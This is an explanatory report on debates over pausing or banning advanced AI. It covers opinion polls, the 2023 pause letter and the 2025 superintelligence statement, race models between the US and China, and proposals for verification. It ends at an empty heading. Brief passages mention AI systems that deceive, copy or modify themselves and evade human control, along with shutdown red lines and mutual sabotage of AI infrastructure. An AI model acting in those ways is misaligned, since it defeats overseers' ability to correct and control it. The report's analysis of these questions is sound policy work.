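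In July 2023, 72 percent of 1,001 voters already preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach, commissioned the poll. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also from the institute, likely voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered.

A pause also needs somebody to enforce it, and people disagree about who should. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Some voters who favour caution would therefore leave oversight to the companies whose work a pause is meant to stop.

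Most people do share one central concern of the existential-risk framing. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43 percent of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

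So "human control" is much more popular than one would expect from extinction warnings. But it commits people to very little, since a company can say it keeps its models under control while building larger ones. Respondents could also call every goal important. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters had to choose between two worries, and more chose economic disruption than AI escaping human control.

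### Support is not salience

Support for a proposal means agreeing with it when asked. Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and it affects whether they write to a legislator or change their vote. Support for proposals on AI is high, but the issue's salience has been low.

People call AI regulation urgent when asked about it alone, but they rank AI below many other issues. In May 2026, 40 percent of voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when Blue Rose Research compared 39 issues for its March report, AI ranked 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in June 2025, people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany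 and Poland also placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Pollsters sometimes leave AI off their lists of issues. Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) offered fifteen answers to a question about the country's biggest issue, and AI was not one of them. Cost of living came first, with 26 percent. Someone worried about losing a job to AI would probably have picked jobs and the economy, so such lists can count worries about AI under other issues.

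Search data are consistent with this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose as the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot.

Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. To test whether a candidate's position could still matter, Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and policy of the candidates they described to respondents. Candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about switching votes deserves some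 scepticism, and the question raised AI without the prices, wars and personalities of a real election.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will make the public care more about AI and lead to testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Another difficulty for supporters of a pause is that people who join over jobs may want something else. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect Americans from job losses caused by AI, 54 percent of respondents chose the creation of well-paid jobs, which a government could promise without slowing AI.

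## How were the calls of 2023 and 2025 for a pause or a ban received?

Most of these polls came after campaigners had asked for a pause and failed to get one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, which no government imposed. Many people signed both texts, though people often signed the 2023 letter for reasons other than wanting a pause.

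### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It became public around 28 March, after people shared the embargoed text on social media. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Work on smaller models and the use of models already on the market could continue.

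The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared, independently audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

Signatories to the 2023 letter gave their reasons mostly as questions. They asked whether people should automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and answered, "That point is now."

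Fortune (2023) listed more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

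Some early signatures on the 2023 letter were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and President Xi Jinping of China, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify signatures, which may explain why its website now shows 31,810 while reports from spring 2023 give more than 50,000.

### What companies and officials did

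OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the letter at an event in April. He dismissed as "sort of silly" an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and we won't be for some time," he said, according to AIwire (2023). He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, observed in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that the one thing the signatories had asked to pause did seem to be on pause. Altman had not said why, and Marcus guessed that preliminary tests had discouraged the company.

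This was not the pause the signatories had requested. Altman's statement was public, but it covered only one company and outsiders could not verify it. Competition continued elsewhere. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) lists, among other developments, Amazon's September announcement that it would invest up to 4 billion dollars in Anthropic. Investments and new products do not show how much computing power a company is using for training, so they are poor evidence of who went beyond GPT-4 in those six months, but they give no sign that anyone slowed down because of the letter.

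The White House neither accepted nor rejected a pause. On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, already addressed a number of the challenges they raised, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way (White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023)).

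Congress held hearings but passed no moratorium. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed these hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law as developments since the letter. The letter may not have caused any of them, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out in the few months before and would have worried officials anyway.

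Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had lost the battle for a moratorium but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Semafor's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that this had been his key goal, because people had been afraid of being called Luddites. Tegmark had an obvious reason to redefine success after the demand for a pause failed, but on 31 March 2023, days after the letter was published, the institute had already written that the proposal could "help channel the political will" for measures that would take longer than six months.

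### Why people signed

In spring 2023, two MIT students asked early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warn about.

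Struckman and Kupiec give no exact number for that majority. In their questionnaires, they asked whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but not about extinction, so the finding depends on how they read interviews and written comments. They wrote the paper for a university course, without peer review, and call their sample exceptionally small and biased. About a quarter of the people they approached took part, and they approached extra signatories from MIT. The interviews show that many early signatories had other motives, but are not enough to work out a percentage for all 30,000.

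Some respondents disagreed with much of what they had signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they expected the letter to get attention. Others hoped to prompt regulators to act or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter had given companies some cover and that they had probably slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

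Their worries about AI were just as varied, and included misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, military use, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to makers releasing products they did not understand, which he called bad engineering. A few worried mainly about extinction. James Koppel, who researches software quality, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

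These interviews also support Tegmark's account of the letter's purpose. Most took place in April and early May 2023, before anyone could know whether companies would pause, and signatories were already saying that they had wanted attention and regulation.

### How the letter became an extinction warning

Readers of an open letter can see who signed it but not why. Struckman and Kupiec point out that only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, became known for their opinions, and people saw the rest simply as supporters. The Future of Life Institute was also known for its work on existential risk.

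Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added to the confusion by arguing in *Time*, just as the letter was becoming known, that it did not go far enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt because he expected that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die".

At the White House briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News went straight from the letter to this sentence and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". Reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre referred to the same comprehensive process she had mentioned when asked about the letter, although the sentence came from a critic of the letter who had argued for a much stronger measure. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* also covers the exchange.

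In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, which did name extinction. Goudarzi (2023) introduced it as "yet another warning" and then recalled the March letter. The comparison was natural, but it made the two texts look like versions of one claim. Readers who saw the letter this way could dismiss all of it if they rejected the claim about extinction. Yet its proposals for watermarks, liability and audits would be worth considering even if AI could never threaten humanity.

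### Objections to a pause

Critics raised several objections that do not depend on a race with China. People concerned with existential risk were also divided over a pause, and a *Debate series* on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023 covered whether to campaign for one.

One objection was that a pause could not be enforced. The blogger Josh Bernoff called the letter purely symbolic. He thought an international agreement would probably take a decade and expected no action until AI had caused a disaster. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation used to train a model was a good proxy for its power, and that very few developers could reach the level in question.

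That answer addresses much of Mitchell's point, although an inspector would first have to learn from OpenAI how much computation GPT-4 had used. It is less convincing for a voluntary pause. The institute suspected that companies wanted to pause but felt pressure from competitors, and it argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. But each company has to trust the others before committing. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because this trust was missing.

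The institute also pointed to the 1970s, when biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA until they agreed on rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar. Those biologists were not competing to sell a popular product, so the example doesn't show that AI companies would do the same. The objection is therefore strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against one ordered by a government, because a government could inspect a few domestic companies.

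Spinellis complained in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit at GPT-4's level would hold OpenAI back while other companies, some of which employed signatories, improved their own models and caught up. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

Spinellis was right that the rule would have helped OpenAI's competitors, since they could keep training up to GPT-4's level. A smaller lead would mainly be a problem for OpenAI, but it would become a public problem if closer competition left the leading company less room for caution after the pause. The institute's reply also raises a doubt about its own proposal. If six months is too short for skilled competitors to catch up, it may also be too short to write safety rules that satisfy a standard of reasonable doubt. A longer pause would allow more time to write the rules, but it would also give competitors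 more time to catch up.

Chip makers would keep producing better chips during a pause, and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Critics call these accumulated chips and methods an overhang. When the pause ended, a company could use all of them in one training run, so its next model might be far more capable than the last, with no intermediate models for people to learn from.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, it doubles in six months and grows 64-fold in three years. The objection is therefore minor for the 2023 proposal but serious for a pause of several years. Even after a long pause, the first new model need not be more powerful than the one companies would have built by that date without a pause. Companies would still miss the experience with intermediate models,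 and that loss has to be weighed against the time gained for safety research. Governments could also require companies to increase their training runs in steps after the pause. The letter touched on this idea by quoting an OpenAI statement that proposed, among other things, limits on the growth of computing power for new models.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on the risks of language models was cited in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, rejected the letter for addressing the wrong harms. In a statement for the Distributed AI Research Institute, they said it ignored worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and accused its supporters of fearmongering and hype (DAIR, 2023). They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also pointed out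 that a footnote listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although those effects had already happened.

The institute replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported laws against them. The criticism of the letter's contents is partly overstated. The signatories had mentioned propaganda and asked for watermarks, which the four researchers also supported, but they ignored the treatment of workers who label data. The criticism of the pause itself is stronger, because companies could have kept selling every existing model and none of the present harms would have stopped. That does not show that a pause is a bad remedy for future harms, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little reason to think that warning about those makes people care less about present ones.

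Some backers of the 2023 pause letter had possible commercial motives. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about 3.5 million euros in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left in 2018 on poor terms. Mostaque and Leahy ran AI companies that a limit on OpenAI might have helped. These are good reasons not to take such signatories' word for anything that outsiders cannot check, but as with the extinction warning, self-interest doesn't make a backer wrong. Most of the professors who signed had nothing to sell, and Altman had a larger commercial interest in rejecting the pause than most signatories had in supporting it.

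### From a pause to a prohibition

By September 2023, Tegmark had replaced his demand for a fixed-term pause with a conditional one. He wanted companies to stop making models more powerful until the models could meet agreed safety standards, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. He thought that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause".

Other campaigners organised street protests. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members want a temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems, and an international agency modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. They first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and later at the Bletchley summit. In May 2024 they protested in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul. Meindertsma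 considered the Bletchley Declaration a small first step towards the binding treaties he wanted, which he compared to the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer.

Stop AI, an activist group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence and has used civil disobedience. Police arrested some members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, during the trial that followed, the San Francisco public defender's office served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a public event. Late that year the group expelled a co-founder after another leader said the co-founder had punched him. When the expelled man disappeared, members feared he might become violent and warned the police and OpenAI. The company locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place.

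PauseAI aims its protests at officials who could negotiate a treaty, while Stop AI tries to obstruct a company directly and use the courtroom for publicity. A few protesters can get attention by blocking a door, but this also gives opponents a chance to talk about the protesters' conduct. Neither group has achieved the halt it wants.

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, though its website dates the text 22 September. The signatories called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. American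 policy was moving in the opposite direction. Three months earlier, Trump's advisers had published their plan to win the AI race.

| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term |
| What allows work to resume | The end of the term, with shared safety rules ready by then | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
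| Who has to act | Companies, then governments if companies do not | Nobody named, though a prohibition needs governments |
| Signatures on the institute's website in 2026 | 31,810 | 134,015 |

The 2025 demand is more drastic because it could last for ever, but it would require less of companies at first. The 2023 pause would have forced a few known developers to change their plans that week. Under a ban on superintelligence, a company can still train its next model as long as it says the model will fall short of superintelligence. The 2025 statement may have attracted more signatures partly because people found it easier to oppose something that did not exist yet than the successor to a product they used. Officials would find the 2025 demand harder to apply, because its threshold is a level of capability rather than an amount of computing power.

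The second condition, public support, is new. The 2023 signatories wanted independent experts to oversee the safety rules and gave the public no say in when training resumed. Under the 2025 proposal, the ban could not be lifted without public support, even if scientists were unanimous. But the 2025 signatories did not say who would measure that support, or whether it had to come from one country or all of them.

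## Does competition with China defeat the case for a pause?

Even a government that took the danger seriously would have to think about China before it ordered its companies to stop. American politicians who use the race argument, President Trump among them, say that slowing down at home would hand the lead to a rival. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- China will keep developing frontier models whatever the United States does.
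- It matters a great deal which country leads.
- Neither country could verify that the other had stopped.
- A pause by one country would barely reduce the danger while the other continued.

If all four premises are true, the United States would lose its lead by pausing and gain no safety. Speakers often leave out the last premise, but without it a pause might still be worth losing the lead.

Three of the disputed questions are empirical: whether China would stop, whether inspectors could verify it, and how a one-sided pause would affect the danger, although nobody can measure that effect yet. The importance of the lead is partly an empirical question, because researchers can study how long leads last, and partly a political judgement about how bad it would be for China to lead. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a pause by one country than against a pause by both,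 because a joint pause would leave the lead roughly where it was.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Two states each choose to pause or race, and the payoffs are only illustrative. Each state gets 6 points if both pause and 4 if both race. A state that races alone gets 10, and the state that paused gets 0. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that costs both states 100 points, with probability p if one state races and q if both do. One state's expected payoffs are therefore:

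| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 6 | 0 − 100p |
| Race | 10 − 100p | 4 − 100q |

Three pairs of risks lead to three different games:

| Risk if one races (p) | Risk if both race (q) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6 | 9 | −1 | 2.4 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5% | 8% | 6 | 5 | −5 | −4 | Do what the rival does |
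| 5% | 10% | 6 | 5 | −5 | −6 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

With risks of 1 and 1.6 percent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.4 points instead of the 6 they would get if both paused. With risks of 5 and 8 percent, they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to pause only if the other does. If the risk when both race rises to 10 percent, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

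A state whose rival has paused gains 4 points by racing, so it should race only if p is below 4 percent. A state whose rival is racing also gains 4 points by racing, so it should race only if doing so adds less than 4 percentage points to the risk, whatever the total risk. Great pessimism about AI can therefore lead someone to support racing. For example, a person who thinks China alone would create a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and that American racing would raise it to 52 percent, should still favour racing.

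Two officials who agree about China can still disagree about a pause, because one puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 5, or because they disagree about the size of the loss. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote Representative Don Beyer, who would not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of "the end of humanity". That chance is too small to stop anyone from racing if extinction counts as a loss of 100 points, but if it counts as a loss of 10,000, the same chance lowers the payoff from racing alone to zero, and a mutual pause becomes better.

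Fear of China weakens the case for a pause. In a game where a state loses 50 points by falling behind, it should join a race unless doing so adds more than 54 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. But real governments can pause briefly, watch the other side and resume, which the game does not allow.

### How a race can erode safety

The game treats the risks as fixed, but competitors can increase them by cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

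The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases lowering safety adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, every team chooses total safety.

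Now suppose that everyone knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and it can afford a safety level of ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
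| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually has the same effect. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took few risks. Raising µ, which makes skill matter more relative to recklessness, always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about capabilities increases it, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skimp on safety.

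Both sides of the pause debate can use this model. It supports attempts to reduce hostility between countries, and it suggests that racing makes AI more dangerous. But a leader is safer when its lead is larger, so people who trust the United States to be careful have a reason to want its lead to be as large as possible.

No team in the model can stop, so the model cannot be used to tell whether teams would keep to a pause. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, that all teams are equally hostile and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose on their own.

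In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for developing its models. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This change has a reasonable defence, since a company that stops while equally capable competitors continue may lose its influence without preventing the dangerous system from being built. But if every company adopted the same rule, only a clear leader would pause, and in a close race nobody would. In the model, a close race is most dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. A government could order all its own companies to pause at once, but not companies abroad.

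### Is the lead worth protecting?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, doubts that speed protects a country. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. He argues that this view makes sense only if leads last, rules seriously slow innovation, and racing without safeguards makes the country safer on balance.

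He rejects all three assumptions. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, citing Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. His evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, where a review found that rules generally had little effect on competitiveness. On security, he warns of cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, bioweapons in the medium term and systems nobody can control in the long term. In his view, countries that remove safeguards to get ahead make all of these more likely, including for themselves.

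The strongest objection to Abiri's claims about security is that his own evidence of short leads weakens them. If a Chinese developer matches an American model within months and publishes the result, American rules keep the model's dangerous abilities from terrorists only until then. Abiri could answer that some rules work whichever model a terrorist uses. For example, if companies that synthesise DNA have to screen their orders, they can refuse a dangerous sequence designed with a Chinese model. Rules that apply only to American developers are harder to defend in this way.

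A short lead could also become permanent. If AI systems began to do most of the work of improving AI, a country three months ahead might pull further away every week. Past gaps cannot rule this out. But the leading country would then have very little time to make its systems safe, so racing would be more dangerous as well as more rewarding.

Abiri defends regulation, so supporters of a pause can use only part of his argument. Environmental standards changed how companies built cars but did not stop them from building cars. Evidence that such rules cost little therefore has no bearing on the cost of a halt.

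Estimates of how far China lags depend on what people measure. In 2024 Wasil and Durgin wrote that most Chinese language models lagged "quite a bit" behind, although one of them, Kimi, performed comparably to GPT-4 under certain conditions. Abiri's two percent is a gap in performance rather than time, and it predates the models of 2026. Such a gap can also shrink because both countries' models are nearing the maximum score on a test.

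China's lag in chips may be larger. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was answering questions about export policy, so he had a reason to stress the American advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

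The United States could pause for six months and still lead if China is years behind. If China is only a few weeks behind, the United States would probably lose its lead by pausing, but a lead that short offers little protection unless progress is about to accelerate. The argument that competition with China rules out a pause is therefore strongest for people who expect that to happen soon.

An American pause would also slow China to the extent that Chinese developers rely on American work. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If that is true, some Chinese progress depends on new American models to copy. Washington could also keep its chip restrictions during a pause, so the American lead would shrink more slowly. But getting China to join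 a pause on those terms would be difficult.

### Would China stop?

Some Chinese experts share the fear of losing control of AI. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from both countries and found a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is "inevitably" catastrophic. China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Scientists from China and Western countries jointly proposed shutting down a system immediately if it crosses certain "red lines".

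These statements show that the concern exists in China, but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They did not search systematically and had no access to private discussions. Most of the strongest warnings came from academics. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports testing systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international institution under the United Nations. It also says developers should share AI technology under open-source terms and "no country should be left behind". Both positions would be hard to reconcile with a pause that kept China in second place.

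Chinese officials were less worried in private, at least in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four attendees, that the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland that year dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

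The mood changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of its hacking abilities. The *Los Angeles Times* reported alarm in both capitals, and three meetings between Trump and Xi followed:

| Meeting in 2026 | What the governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Most of the agenda |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for serious AI incidents | When the channel starts, which incidents count and what each side must share |
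| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | A written text and any means of checking |

Chinese and US officials held their first talks on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A few days later, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, but left much about it undefined, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) on the Greek technology site InfoCom. Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also expected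 the two sides to compare methods in November for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The Shenzhen agreement on human control of military AI was less substantial than it sounded. Bessent announced it on television, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

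At his meeting with Trump, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the regional summit in the same city that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

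None of these agreements limits model training, so they do not show whether China would accept a mutual pause. But Chinese leaders now discuss human control of AI, which their delegation had dismissed two years earlier. Xi may also hope that safety talks will lead to weaker chip controls. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

One can still reasonably predict that China would refuse a pause. But a Chinese official could make the same prediction about the United States and quote the US president as evidence. If each government declines to propose a pause because it expects the other to refuse, neither will learn whether the other would have agreed.

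### Could each side check the other?

Proposals for checking a rival's AI work often borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Several compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, because AI developers cannot easily do without the chips and governments can try to control their supply.

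A verification scheme could start with those chips. Each government would register its large stocks, and inspectors would count the chips and visit the data centres. They could examine power use and records of computation to tell whether a centre was training a large new model or running an existing one. A government could try to cheat by hiding chips or splitting a training run among many small sites. The parties would also have to lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved.

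Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. In the game with risks of 5 and 8 percent, a state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause too. With risks of 1 and 1.6 percent, expecting the rival to pause is not enough, because a state gets 9 points by racing while its rival pauses and only 6 if both pause. But if inspectors detect cheating with probability d, early enough for the rival to resume and bring both states down to 2.4 points, cheating is worth 9 − 6.6d points on average. That is less than 6 once d exceeds about 45 percent. Real inspectors might need to do much better, since a secret training run could finish before the other side reacted.

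The claim that nobody can verify a pause is therefore too strong, though nobody has shown that the United States and China could verify one. Inspections also reveal secrets. One study in Hatz's review, on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Even the incident channel will take considerable work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

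AI may also be harder to control than nuclear weapons because companies do much of the work, the technology has uses throughout the economy, its progress is fast and hard to predict, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because the failures of nuclear arms control are instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Sullivan's remark about traps suggests that China would react the same way to a pause that froze an American lead.

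Some researchers look for ways to restrain AI development without inspectors. One proposal in the review, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each country can sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, both may be deterred from seeking dominance through superintelligence. But a government would have to know how close its rival was to superintelligence, which is much the same problem that inspectors face, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

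The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful than the Baruch Plan. The same study argues that the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China already share a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and Bessent has said he wants to work with Beijing on this. But the treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons and mainly restricted other countries, whereas a pause would mainly restrict the two countries leading in AI.

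## How were the calls of 2026 to slow or stop received?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly said that their industry should slow down. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and the House of Representatives prepared to leave for the midterm campaign with no AI bill close to becoming law. Few of the people who warned of the danger wanted a full pause, though their opponents often responded as if they all did.

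### Who asked for what

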